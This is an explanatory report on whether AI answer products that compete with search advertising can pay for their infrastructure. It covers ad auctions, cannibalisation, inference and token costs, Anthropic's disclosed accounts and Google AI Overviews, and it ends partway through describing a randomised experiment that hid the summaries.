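# Can AI products that compete with search advertising pay for their infrastructure?

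## How search advertising earns money, and how an AI answer can reduce it

In search advertising, companies pay for space on a search engine's results page to reach people while they are looking for something. Google is by far the largest seller of this space. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported revenue of $119.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026, of which $63.3 billion came from "Google Search & other" (Alphabet, 2026). Since 2023, Google and several other companies that depend on advertising have added AI-written answers to their services, and they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to run the models. A person who has just read a full answer has less reason to click on an ad. The new product can therefore bring in money and still reduce its owner's total revenue, because it draws people away from a page that earned more. The revenue a company loses when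 customers move from an existing product to its own new one is usually called cannibalisation.

### The auction behind a search ad

Each time someone enters a query, Google auctions ad space to advertisers who want to appear for those words, with separate auctions for different places on the page. Each advertiser sets a bid in advance, the most it will normally pay for one click. The highest bid does not always win, because Google decides which ads appear, and in what order, using a score called Ad Rank. Google's help pages for advertisers list six factors in the score: the bid; the quality of the ad and the page it links to; the likely effect of additions such as a phone number or extra links; minimum quality thresholds; the context, including the user's location, device and time of day; and how close the competing ads are to one another.

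An advertiser pays only if the user clicks, and usually pays less than its bid. It pays just enough to beat the next advertiser down, or to meet Google's minimum if there is none. Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* gives an example with five advertisers whose Ad Ranks are 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5. An ad needs an Ad Rank of 40 to appear above the search results and 8 to appear below them. Above the results, the advertiser at 80 pays enough to beat 50, and the advertiser at 50 pays enough to meet the minimum of 40 because no other ad qualifies for the top. Below the results, the advertiser at 30 pays enough to beat 10, and the advertiser at 10 pays enough to meet the minimum of 8. The advertiser at 5 doesn't appear.

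That example doesn't show how ranks become prices. In the textbook version of this auction, an advertiser's rank is its bid multiplied by a quality score. An advertiser who bids $8 with a quality score of 10 has a rank of 80, and pays $5.01 a click to stay above a rival with a rank of 50. Google's revenue from the click therefore depends heavily on the runner-up. When six insurers want the same person, the price rises towards what that person is worth to them, while an advertiser with no rivals pays the minimum.

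Many queries, such as one for the date of a battle, attract no bids because advertisers have nothing to sell to the person searching. On other queries, advertisers can bid more when they make more from each sale. Suppose an insurer makes $600 on a new policy, a shop makes $5 on a phone case, and each makes a sale to one in twenty people who click its ad. The insurer can pay up to $30 a click before it loses money, and the shop can pay up to 25 cents.

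Revenue therefore comes mostly from a small share of searches. An exhibit from the US government's antitrust case against Google ranks the queries that earned the company the most in the United States during one week of September 2018. According to Search Engine Land's *20 most profitable Google queries revealed during antitrust trial*, they included searches for iPhones, insurance and cheap flights, as well as company names such as Uber and AT&T, which people type to reach a site they already have in mind. The public copy is heavily redacted and omits the sums, so how concentrated the revenue is remains an inference from the way the auction works. If that inference is right, a company could let an AI model answer many factual questions and lose very little advertising revenue, but it could lose much more if the model also answered insurance searches.

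### From clicks to revenue

Put together, these pieces give a search company's advertising revenue:

revenue = queries × paid clicks per query × cost per click

A paid click is a user's click on an ad, for which the advertiser pays, and cost per click is the average price of a paid click. Multiplying paid clicks per query by cost per click gives revenue per query, averaged over all queries, including the many that show no ad. Google (2023) used similar arithmetic in an internal slide, "How Google Makes Money on Search", which became public through the antitrust case. In the slide, Google multiplies the number of queries by revenue per thousand queries to get revenue. It further splits revenue per thousand queries into the share of queries with an ad, the "ad depth" (roughly, the number of ads on such a page) and the click-through rate (the share of displayed ads that users click).

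The identity agrees well with Alphabet's accounts. For the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported 13% more paid clicks than a year earlier, at a cost per click 3% higher. Multiplying 1.13 by 1.03 gives revenue growth of about 16%, close to the 17% reported for Google Search & other. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's next filing that clicks rose by 8% and cost per click by 4% in the third quarter, which gives growth of about 12%. Alphabet does not publish a matching count of queries, so outsiders cannot tell whether the extra clicks came from more searches or more clicks per search. The click figures also include clicks in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play.

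An AI answer can change the number of queries, the paid clicks per query and the cost per click. People may ask more questions, including ones they would never have typed into a search box. Paid clicks per query may fall, because a long written answer leaves less room for ads near the top of the page and gives the reader less reason to go elsewhere. Cost per click could rise or fall. A detailed question tells advertisers more about what the person wants, so they may pay more to reach them, but fewer advertisers may compete over an unusual question, and the price then drops towards the minimum.

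Rising revenue is weak evidence against cannibalisation, because the number of queries and the revenue per query can move in opposite directions. If queries grow by 20% and revenue per query falls by 10%, revenue still grows by 8%. Something like this seems to be happening at Google. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company named lower earnings from AI Mode, its conversational form of search, as one reason for slower search growth.

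Google pays part of its advertising revenue to browser makers, phone makers and partner sites for sending it users. These payments, called traffic acquisition costs, were $16.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 19.8% of Alphabet's advertising revenue. The share for search alone is lower, because Google passes on most of what it earns from ads on partner sites.

### Why the owner of the old product gains less from the new one

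Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared how much a monopolist and an outside inventor would gain from an invention that makes a product cheaper to produce. The outside inventor would license it to a competitive industry. The invention cannibalises the monopolist's existing profit, P, so a new profit of P′ is a gain of only P′ − P. The outside inventor has no existing profit to lose and, if the saving is large enough, can charge royalties worth the whole of P′. If P is 10 and P′ is 12, such an invention is worth 2 to the monopolist and 12 to the outsider. If it costs 5 to develop, only the outsider has a financial reason to develop it.

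If the saving is smaller, the outsider cannot collect all of P′, because producers would return to the old method if the royalty exceeded the saving per unit. Arrow proved that the outsider still gains more than the monopolist, because it collects the saving on the larger output of a competitive industry. The difference between their gains grows as the invention improves, until it reaches P. Economists later named this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new profit partly replaces profit it already had.

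Arrow's result assumes that only the monopolist can invent, which fits search badly in the 2020s. He wrote that a temporary monopoly, open to newcomers with innovations of their own, is closer to the competitive case. *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly*, by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982), examines what happens when a rival can also invent. If the rival will bring out the invention anyway, the incumbent cannot keep P whatever it does, so it should compare P′ with the smaller profit it would have left once the rival arrived. Since one seller generally earns more than two competing sellers earn between them, the incumbent may have a stronger reason to invest than the rival.

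Arrow's comparison also concerns a cheaper way to make the same product, whereas an AI answer is a different product that people can use alongside the old results page. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking can reverse for new products of this kind. In one of its models, a monopolist who would sell both the old and new products has more to gain than an innovator who must compete with the old product's seller, provided the new product is better. A plausible reason is that the monopolist can set both prices together, while two rivals undercut each other. Searchers pay no price, so the model applies only loosely to search.

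In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School describes how leading disk-drive makers lost their market to makers of smaller drives. The leaders often had the technology, but their best customers had no use for small drives, which at first held less data and earned thinner margins. It therefore seemed sensible to managers to put money and engineers into projects that promised more profit. By the time small drives were good enough for the main market, newcomers that had learned to operate on thin margins had taken it.

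In a 2008 *Harvard Business Review* article, Christensen, Stephen Kaufman and Willy Shih argued that managers misjudge the return on a new product because they compare it with a future in which the old product keeps earning what it does today. That comparison is wrong if a rival is about to take those earnings. This is why firms are often advised to replace their own products before somebody else does, and why Christensen recommended giving the job to a separate unit that does not depend on the old product's margins. Hewlett-Packard, for example, ran its inkjet printer business apart from its laser printer business and let the two compete.

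Search matches this history in part. The new product has a thin margin, at least so far, but existing customers are not indifferent to it, because the people who want AI answers are largely the people who already use search. Admirers of the advice also tend to overlook that a firm that overrates the threat from rivals gives up good profits for nothing.

### The profit on one AI query

How large the threat must be is a matter of arithmetic, and a single query is enough to show it. When an AI feature answers a query, the company earns revenue rₐ and bears a direct cost cₐ, which leaves rₐ − cₐ. On the ordinary search page the same query would have earned rₛ at a cost of cₛ. The company forgoes that search profit only if the query would have reached its search page in the first place, and some would not:

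- A share i of the AI queries is incremental, meaning that users would not have made them on the company's service without the AI feature.
- A share d consists of queries that users used to type into the company's search box and would have taken to a rival if the company had offered no AI answers.

Strictly speaking, the queries in d are incremental too, since the company would have lost them. The formula counts them apart because i reflects new demand and d reflects competition. What remains, 1 − i − d, is the share of displaced queries, which would otherwise have gone to the company's own search page. The average change in profit per AI query is therefore

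(rₐ − cₐ) − (1 − i − d)(rₛ − cₛ)

In an example with invented numbers, an ordinary search earns 4 cents and costs 0.5 cents, for a profit of 3.5 cents. An AI answer earns 1.5 cents and also costs 0.5 cents, for a profit of 1 cent. Sixty percent of the AI queries are incremental.

| Per 100 AI answers (illustrative) | No queries would have left (d = 0) | A fifth would have left (d = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
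| Incremental queries | 60 | 60 |
| Queries a rival would have taken | 0 | 20 |
| Displaced queries | 40 | 20 |
| Profit on the AI answers | 100 cents | 100 cents |
| Search profit forgone | 140 cents | 70 cents |
| Change in profit | −40 cents | +30 cents |

That is a loss of 0.4 cents per query if nobody would have left, and a gain of 0.3 cents if a fifth of the queries would have. The two columns differ only in what users would have done without the product. A newcomer with no search business has no search revenue to lose, so it makes the full 1 cent on every answer, an example of Arrow's replacement effect.

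At these prices, the AI feature pays for itself if displaced queries make up less than 1/3.5, or about 29%, of the total. With i at 0.6, that requires d to be a little over 11%. Even if AI answers cost nothing to serve, the loss of 0.4 cents at d = 0 would become a gain of only 0.1 cents. Raising the revenue on each answer from 1.5 to 1.9 cents would eliminate the loss without reducing computing costs.

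Search revenue varies by query, so the rₛ in the formula should be what the displaced queries would have earned, which may be far from the average over all searches. The company loses almost no revenue if users ask the AI feature about their history homework but still search for "car insurance". If they move their insurance questions to the AI feature too, the average understates the loss.

The share d is the hardest number to estimate. A company can roughly estimate i by withholding the AI feature from some users for a few weeks and counting their searches. But a short test will miss most of the movement to a rival, which happens over months or years and depends partly on what the rival does in that time. Managers can therefore justify any AI product that makes some profit on each answer by assuming a large enough d. On the other hand, the formula treats each query separately, so it omits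 the other searches a company loses when a customer leaves. Someone who goes to a rival for help with homework may later ask about insurance there as well.

### Paying for the data centre first

A company can earn more from each AI answer than it spends on electricity and staff to produce it and still never recover what it paid for the servers, because it buys them before it knows how many queries they will answer. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets such as servers and data centres. Depreciation is the yearly charge that spreads the cost of an asset over its expected useful life. A $60,000 server expected to last six years takes $60,000 of cash at the start, then reduces profit by $10,000 in each of the six years. If it produces two million answers a year, depreciation is half a cent an answer, which could be the whole of cₐ in the example above. If it produces only one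 million, depreciation is one cent an answer, and the gain of 0.3 cents becomes a loss of 0.2 cents. Alphabet tells its investors that the costs of running its technical infrastructure are "generally less variable" and may not rise and fall with revenue. Its capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was $51.4 billion, or 121% of the cash from its operations, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

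## What it costs to serve an AI answer

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a common worry about AI in search was that each answer would cost too much to produce. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a standard keyword search. He meant the inference cost, which is the cost of running a trained model to produce answers and excludes the cost of training it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already put ChatGPT's computing costs at a couple of cents or more per conversation, according to *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023), Inquirer Business's reprint of the Reuters story.

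Analysts used such figures to estimate annual costs. The bank Morgan Stanley estimated that Google had handled 3.3 trillion searches in 2022 at about a fifth of a cent each. It projected that Google's expenses would be $6 billion higher by 2024 if a model like ChatGPT answered half of its searches in 50 words apiece. Boughedda (2023) reports the bank's rule of thumb as $1.2 billion for every 10% of searches, which gives the same total. Patel and Ahmad (2023), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, calculated in *Peeling The Onion's Layers* that adding ChatGPT as it then stood to every Google search would cost $36 billion, more than half of Alphabet's 2022 net income. SemiAnalysis also estimated a cost of $3 billion for a version that ran on Google's own chips with other savings.

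These estimates are inconsistent. At 2022 search volumes, Morgan Stanley's $6 billion works out to an extra 0.36 cents per AI answer. Adding that to the 0.2 cents for an ordinary search makes an AI query a little under three times as expensive, well below Hennessy's estimate of ten times. At ten times the cost, moving half of all searches to AI would have added about $30 billion.

The $36 billion also works out at about 0.36 cents a search, but only because SemiAnalysis' *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* assumes 320,000 searches a second. Outsiders did not know the true number in 2023, and this figure, about 10 trillion a year, is three times Morgan Stanley's. (Google said in 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion.) The two firms also assumed answers of very different lengths. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* later pointed out that SemiAnalysis assumed 4,000 tokens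 of input and 2,000 of output for each ChatGPT query. A token is the unit of text that models process, roughly three quarters of an English word, so SemiAnalysis was pricing an answer of 1,500 words, thirty times as long as Morgan Stanley's 50.

Hennessy expected engineers to bring inference costs down and called them "a couple year problem at worst". Richard Socher said that a chat feature and other new AI tools had already raised expenses at his small search engine, You.com, by 30% to 50%. That is compatible with a tenfold cost per query if few queries used the chat feature, or if most of the company's expenses did not depend on the number of queries.

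### From an hour of chip time to a token

AI models run on accelerators, chips that do many multiplications at once. The operator pays for an accelerator by the hour, in rent or depreciation, so the cost of a token depends on how many tokens the chip processes in that hour.

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. The weights are the billions of numbers that the model learned in training. Suppose they take up 100 gigabytes and the chip can read 5,000 gigabytes a second. It can read them all 50 times a second, so it writes 50 tokens a second for a single user. If the chip costs $3 an hour, a million tokens cost $16.67.

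Much of the chip sits idle in that case because its arithmetic units are waiting for data from memory. Operators therefore batch users' requests, so that each pass through the weights produces one token for every request in the batch. With 40 requests in the batch, the same chip can produce up to 2,000 tokens a second for the same $3 an hour. Memory limits the size of a batch because each conversation needs its own space to hold what the model has already processed, and longer prompts leave room for fewer users. Larger batches also make everyone wait longer.

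The last factor is utilisation, the share of the time that the chip has work to do. People search less at night, and a company needs enough chips for its busiest hour. Putting these together:

cost per million tokens = 1,000,000 × price per hour ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second × utilisation)

| $3 chip (illustrative) | Tokens per second when busy | Utilisation | Cost per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
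| One request at a time | 50 | 100% | $16.67 |
| 40 requests at a time | 2,000 | 100% | $0.42 |
| 40 requests at a time | 2,000 | 50% | $0.83 |

The cost per token can therefore differ by a factor of forty on the same chip with the same model. Unlike a small rival, a service with hundreds of millions of users can fill large batches at almost any hour, which is one reason to expect Google's cost per answer to be lower than a newcomer's.

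Reading a token costs less than writing one, because the whole prompt is available at the start and the chip can process its tokens together, whereas it has to write the answer one token at a time. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, charges five times as much for a token its Opus model writes as for one it reads, and that the ratio is six for OpenAI's Sol and Luna models. PitchBook attributes the gap to physics rather than a choice about margins.

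### A short summary and a long answer

Search companies do not publish their cost per token, but the prices that model developers charge other businesses give a rough guide. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile updated in November 2026, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, and Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50.

If a model reads 2,000 tokens of search results and writes a summary of 150 tokens, or about 110 words, the reading costs 0.4 cents and the writing 0.15 cents at Sonnet's prices. To answer a request for a comparison of family health insurance plans, the model might read 50,000 tokens of web pages and write 20,000 tokens, most of them reasoning that the user never sees.

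| Price of one answer | Short summary | Long reasoning answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Tokens written | 150 | 20,000 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.55 cents | 30 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | 1.1 cents | 60 cents |
| Fable 5.1 | 2.75 cents | $1.50 |

On the same model, the long answer costs about 55 times as much as the summary. Harder questions tend to go to better models, and moving the long answer from Sonnet to Opus raises the ratio to 109. The token counts are assumptions, but the long answer would still cost far more than the summary under other reasonable counts.

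Advertising can pay for a half-cent summary much more easily than for a 60-cent answer. At its second-quarter 2026 rate, Alphabet's search revenue is about $253 billion a year. Divided by the 5 trillion annual searches Google has reported, that is about 5 cents a search, though the true average is probably lower because the number of searches has grown since Google gave that count. A half-cent summary uses about a tenth of that revenue. A 60-cent answer would use up the average revenue from twelve searches, so a company that doesn't charge for each answer needs either subscription revenue or an unusually valuable ad click, which a question about health insurance might bring.

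List prices can be far above or below the cost of serving. A developer with a strong product charges much more than it spends on serving, while PitchBook argues that the lowest prices in the market are below serving cost, with lenders covering the difference. Thrad's *ChatGPT Cost Per Query* starts from list prices, adjusts for OpenAI's lower internal costs, and estimates that an average free query costs 0.3 to 0.8 cents in 2026. At 15 billion free queries a week, that would be $2.3 billion to $6.2 billion a year. Thrad calls its figures directional, and because it sells advertising in AI chatbots, it has an interest in showing that ads are needed to pay for free users.

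A newcomer also has to pay for search results. A June 2025 post on neonvagabond.xyz reported that developers paid 1.5 cents a query for raw results from Microsoft's Bing at the cheapest tier, and 0.5 to 0.9 cents from Brave, a smaller search engine. At those rates, the results used in a short summary cost at least as much as running the model on them. Google already has its own index, so when it adds a summary to a search it would have run anyway, the only extra cost is running the model.

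### What made tokens cheaper

The price of using an AI model of a given ability has fallen quickly. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites an estimate by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that it falls about tenfold each year, and one by Epoch AI of about thirteenfold. A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost $60 in 2021 and 6 cents in 2024.

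Much of the fall in the cost of serving an answer came from using smaller models. A chip reads a smaller model's weights faster and can fit more users' requests beside them in memory. To keep the quality up, developers use distillation, in which they train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Google launched its chatbot Bard in 2023 on a reduced version of its LaMDA model because that needed much less computing power. Small models are well suited to summarising search results because the facts are in the retrieved pages and don't have to be stored in the model's weights.

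Mixture-of-experts models reduce computation in another way. The developer divides much of the network into many parts, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token. The operator still needs enough memory for all the weights, so the design is most economical at large scale, where the operator can spread the experts over many chips and keep them all busy.

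Caching means storing work for reuse. If thousands of people type the same question in a day, a search company can generate the answer once and show it to all of them, and each use after the first costs almost nothing. When the questions differ but begin with the same long instructions or the same document, the operator can store the model's processing of that shared part. Anthropic passes on some of this saving by charging less for input it has already processed. Caching helps less with long, personal conversations, because few of them repeat.

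A company that uses custom chips avoids part of the margin it would otherwise pay to Nvidia, the largest seller of accelerators, and its engineers can design the chips around its own models. Google has used its own chips, called TPUs, since 2015. Better software also gets more work out of any chip. *Who Captures the Value If AI Inference Becomes Cheap?* (lesbarclays) cites Nvidia figures in which software updates alone cut the cost of running open models on its B200 chip from 11 cents to 2 cents per million tokens in two months. At 2 cents, the 2,150 tokens of the short summary would cost less than a hundredth of a cent. The 2-cent figure is Nvidia's own benchmark, measured on a busy machine with models weaker than the ones Anthropic charges for, but it suggests that a plain summary may cost a company with good engineers very little.

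Google has also reported falling costs. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that the company had cut the machine cost of queries with AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results, by more than 90% in 18 months, while doubling the size of the model. In February 2026, he said that the cost of serving a unit of Gemini, Google's main family of models, had fallen by 78% during 2025. A 90% cut leaves a tenth of the original cost, so if AI answers really began at ten times the cost of a search, Hennessy's estimate of a couple of years was about right. But Google gave no starting cost in either case, and outsiders can't check the percentages or convert them into a cost per answer.

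### Electricity per prompt

Energy is the only part of the cost for which Google has published a measurement. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, a paper Google released in August 2025, reported that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. That figure includes the accelerators, the ordinary processors and memory that support them, idle reserve machines, and overheads such as cooling. The accelerators used a little over half of the total. The median had fallen 33-fold in a year, mostly because of changes to the models and the software that runs them.

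People still cite an older estimate of about 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT query. Epoch AI traced it to SemiAnalysis's February 2023 cost model, which assumed 1,500-word answers and older chips. Epoch estimated about 0.3 watt-hours using more typical answer lengths and newer hardware. The two modern estimates are reassuringly close, given that they come from different companies and methods.

At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the 0.24 watt-hours used by a prompt cost 0.0024 cents, or about one cent for every 400 prompts. Electricity is a small part of the cost of an ordinary answer, and most of the rest is the chips and the buildings that house them. Cheaper electricity would therefore add little to the profit on an answer, although data centres need a great deal of power in total and a shortage can delay them.

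A median also doesn't show how much energy the most demanding prompts use. If 95 of every 100 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours and the other five use 100 times as much, the median is still 0.24 watt-hours, but the average is 1.4. Google's figure covers text prompts in one app in May 2025. It excludes images, video, training energy and AI answers on the search page.

### Why the total bill keeps growing

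Cheaper tokens have not lowered companies' bills, because companies use the savings to do more for each user. If the cost of a token falls by 90% and an answer takes twenty times as many tokens, the answer costs twice as much. Reasoning models use more tokens by design, writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and longer chains usually give better results on hard questions. According to the post by lesbarclays, more capable models often need more computation per query even as the cost of any fixed ability drops.

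Images also add to the token count, because a model converts a photo into hundreds or thousands of tokens before answering a question about it. Generating an image costs more than reading one. In August 2025, Google charged developers about 3.9 cents for each image generated by its Gemini 2.5 Flash model, seven times the price of the short summary.

Agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, use far more tokens. An agent may search, read, write code, run it and correct its mistakes, calling the model again at each step. Sacra describes a biology project in September 2026 in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours. That many tokens would produce 98,000 short summaries, and at Sonnet's list prices they would cost between $420 and $2,100, depending on how many of them the agents wrote.

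The number of users and uses is also growing. Google said in May 2025 that its products were processing 480 trillion tokens a month, about fifty times the 9.7 trillion of a year earlier. Even if the cost of each token fell by 90%, processing fifty times as many would cost five times as much. Anthropic cut its prices in 2026, which by its own estimate lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third. Yet its accounts show that it spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025.

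A search company has more control over the cost of an answer than a company that sells agents does. It can answer most questions with a cheap summary from a small model and keep long reasoning for the few that need it, or for people who pay. But if a rival gives users a carefully researched answer to every question and they come to expect one, the search company will have to bear the cost of matching it, even when a cheaper answer would be adequate.

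### Anthropic's accounts and the meaning of a margin

Anthropic's costs are useful evidence because Google does not report the finances of its AI answers separately, while Anthropic had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue reveals little about search, because it sells subscriptions and metered use of its models and carries no advertising. In *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) call Anthropic's October filing the first largely audited view of the finances of a leading AI company. They also object that it left out the number of tokens Anthropic processes, its revenue and cost per token, and how much of its contracted capacity is in use. Oil companies in the United States must report their production and the average price and cost of a barrel, and Strauss and O'Reilly want equivalent reporting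 for tokens.

Anthropic reports its total cost for compute and infrastructure. Lorica (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO* that the company earned about 40 cents of revenue for each dollar of that cost in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, when revenue was $17.0 billion and compute cost $9.9 billion.

The drop shows how much the timing of purchases matters. Anthropic usually contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that pays for its planes whether or not the seats are full. In the second quarter, revenue grew by 144% and compute costs by 64%, so more of the capacity was in use. In the third, revenue grew by 47% and compute costs by 77%. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company bought $5.0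 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. These purchases and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

The 85% margin that commentators quoted after the filing covers inference alone, so it is compatible with a loss. *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, 许's Chinese account of a panel discussion at SemiAnalysis, reports that the firm put Anthropic's gross margin on inference at 85% and its margin on additional revenue at nearly 90%. These two margins measure different things, and neither measures the profit of the whole company. Gross margin is revenue minus the direct cost of what a company sells, as a share of revenue, so for an AI company it depends on which computing costs count as direct.

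| Costs subtracted from Anthropic's revenue | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference only (SemiAnalysis, period not stated) | about 85% | about 85% |
| All compute and infrastructure, including training | 52% | 42% |
| All operating costs | 8% | −3% |

If the 85% gross margin is right for the second quarter, serving customers accounted for about $1.7 billion of a compute bill of about $5.6 billion. The other $3.8 billion or so went to training, research, spare capacity and other uses, perhaps including free users. Anthropic does not give the split. If free users accounted for $1 billion of it, a figure used here only for illustration, counting them as a cost of sales would lower the margin from 85% to about 76%. PitchBook (2026), working from compute data before the public filing, had estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the same quarter. Such different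 estimates are to be expected when the definitions are not settled. Anthropic also pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud marketplaces bring in more than 40% of its revenue, but it does not break out this cost.

Training can reasonably be left out, because it costs the same whether the model answers a thousand questions or a trillion, and so should not affect the decision to serve one more. At a margin of 85%, the short summary with a list price of 0.55 cents would cost less than a tenth of a cent to serve, and the long answer on Opus, with a list price of 60 cents, would cost 9 cents. These are averages over very different customers and models, but they suggest that an answer can be cheap to serve even when the company providing it is losing money.

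The argument is weaker over a whole year. Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis said on the panel that about 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released since April. Customers who move to new models that quickly would presumably leave a company that stopped making them, so training looks more like a running cost than a one-off investment.

The cost of serving free users is simpler to account for at a search company, because almost all of its users pay nothing. A seller of subscriptions might treat that cost as a marketing expense, but a search company cannot, since its free users are the people who see the ads. Training costs are harder to assign. Google uses Gemini in its cloud business and office software as well as in search, so how much of the training cost belongs to one search answer depends on how the company chooses to divide it.

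## Google AI Overviews: summaries shown beside ads

AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google adds to its ordinary results page. People search as usual, and Google decides which queries get a summary. A version of the Gemini model reads pages that the search engine has found, writes a short answer and links to its sources. The free listings and any ads remain on the page, though often further down. Because Google keeps the ordinary results page, advertising has a better chance of surviving here than in other forms of AI search.

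Google made the summaries a default feature for US users on 15 May 2024. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, date the European Union launch to early 2025, by which time Google had extended the summaries to more than 100 countries. Google counted 1.5 billion monthly users in April 2025 and over 2 billion that October.

Estimates of how many searches get a summary depend on which searches are studied. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed 900 US adults through March 2025 and found summaries on about 18% of their searches. In an experiment in early 2026, the figure was 42%. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, got summaries for 13.7% of the 55,393 trending queries they sent to Google that spring, half of which were about sport. In the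 same data, summaries appeared for 65% of queries phrased as questions, compared with under 10% of the rest, and for 84% of queries beginning with "how". Advertisers have little to sell to most people who ask such questions, so many of the summaries probably appear on pages that never earned much.

### Above, below and inside

Google shows ads above the summary, below it and sometimes within it. An ad above the summary keeps the best position on the page. An ad below it may appear a full screen further down, where fewer people will see it. An ad inside the summary has a new position, next to the text that made it relevant. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said on Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that the company was still extending ads in English-language summaries to more countries, on computers and phones.

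Ads and summaries seldom appeared together on the pages that Xu and colleagues collected. Of 7,583 pages with a summary, 164 (2.2%) also carried an ad, 39 had an ad above the summary, and none had one inside it. Xu and colleagues conclude that summaries leave Google's advertising space intact, but counting ads can't establish that, because an ad can stay on the page and lose its clicks. As they acknowledge, their sample also contains few shopping queries, where losing ad revenue would hurt Google.

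### "Approximately the same rate"

Google does not publish its revenue from pages with summaries. After Alphabet reported its results for the first quarter of 2026, Search Engine Journal noted that the company had not disclosed click rates for its AI features or the split of revenue between AI and traditional search ads. Investors instead have a statement that Schindler repeated through 2025.

In April 2025, a JPMorgan analyst quoted Google's claim of "monetization at approximately the same rate" and asked what it meant for click rates and sales. Schindler replied that it wasn't the moment to go into such details, Search Engine Land reported. Schindler repeated the claim in July. AdExchanger's *Alphabet's Revenue Skyrockets And AI Overviews Gobble More Of The Search Pie* describes it as comparing a response with an AI Overview to a traditional search. Schindler gave the fullest version on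 29 October 2025, saying that the claim held overall, even with the "current baseline of ads" above, below and within the AI response.

Schindler did not use the phrase in his prepared remarks or answers on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* in February 2026. When asked how Google's views on earning money from AI search were evolving, he talked about growth in queries and showing ads on longer searches that had been hard to earn from. Executives drop phrases for many reasons, so the omission is weak evidence that the rate had changed.

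The claim covers only AI Overviews. In October 2025, Google was still testing ads in AI Mode, and Southern reported that Google later gave AI Mode's lower earnings as one reason for slower growth. The two products have since become harder to separate. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, describes them as "one seamless search experience", and a person who reads a summary and then asks a follow-up question in AI Mode has used both.

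Even for AI Overviews, the claim is hard to interpret. Google has not said whether it compares the same queries with and without a summary, or pages that have summaries with pages that don't. The first comparison would isolate the summary's effect, while the second would mostly reflect the kinds of question people ask. "Overall" describes an average, so gains on queries that used to earn nothing could hide losses on valuable ones. The rate also covers only revenue, not the added cost of the summary.

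That cost means Google needs some extra searches to profit from the summaries. Take the invented search from earlier, which earns 4 cents and costs 0.5 cents, and suppose a summary adds 0.2 cents to the cost and leaves the revenue unchanged. Google then makes 0.2 cents less on every search people would have made anyway and gains 3.3 cents on every extra search. It breaks even if a little under 6% of the searches with summaries are extra.

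Google says it meets this threshold. According to PPC Land's *Google AI Overviews drive 10% search growth as Alphabet reports $96.4B revenue* (2025), the company told investors in July 2025 that summaries were bringing in over 10% more queries of the types that show them. If so, about one in eleven of those queries is extra, and Google gains about 0.12 cents on the average query in the example. This estimate assumes that the extra searches earn as much as the others. If they are mostly idle follow-up questions, they earn less, and Google may be paying for summaries that attract no advertisers.

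### An experiment that hid the summaries

The best independent evidence comes from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), a randomised experiment by researchers at the Indian School of Business and Carnegie Mellon University. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Each participant installed an extension that recorded their desktop searches and clicks for two weeks between 7 January and 10 February 2026.

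The extension then did one of three things, chosen at random for each person. For the 396 people in the control group, it changed nothing. For another 374, it removed each AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. Over 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

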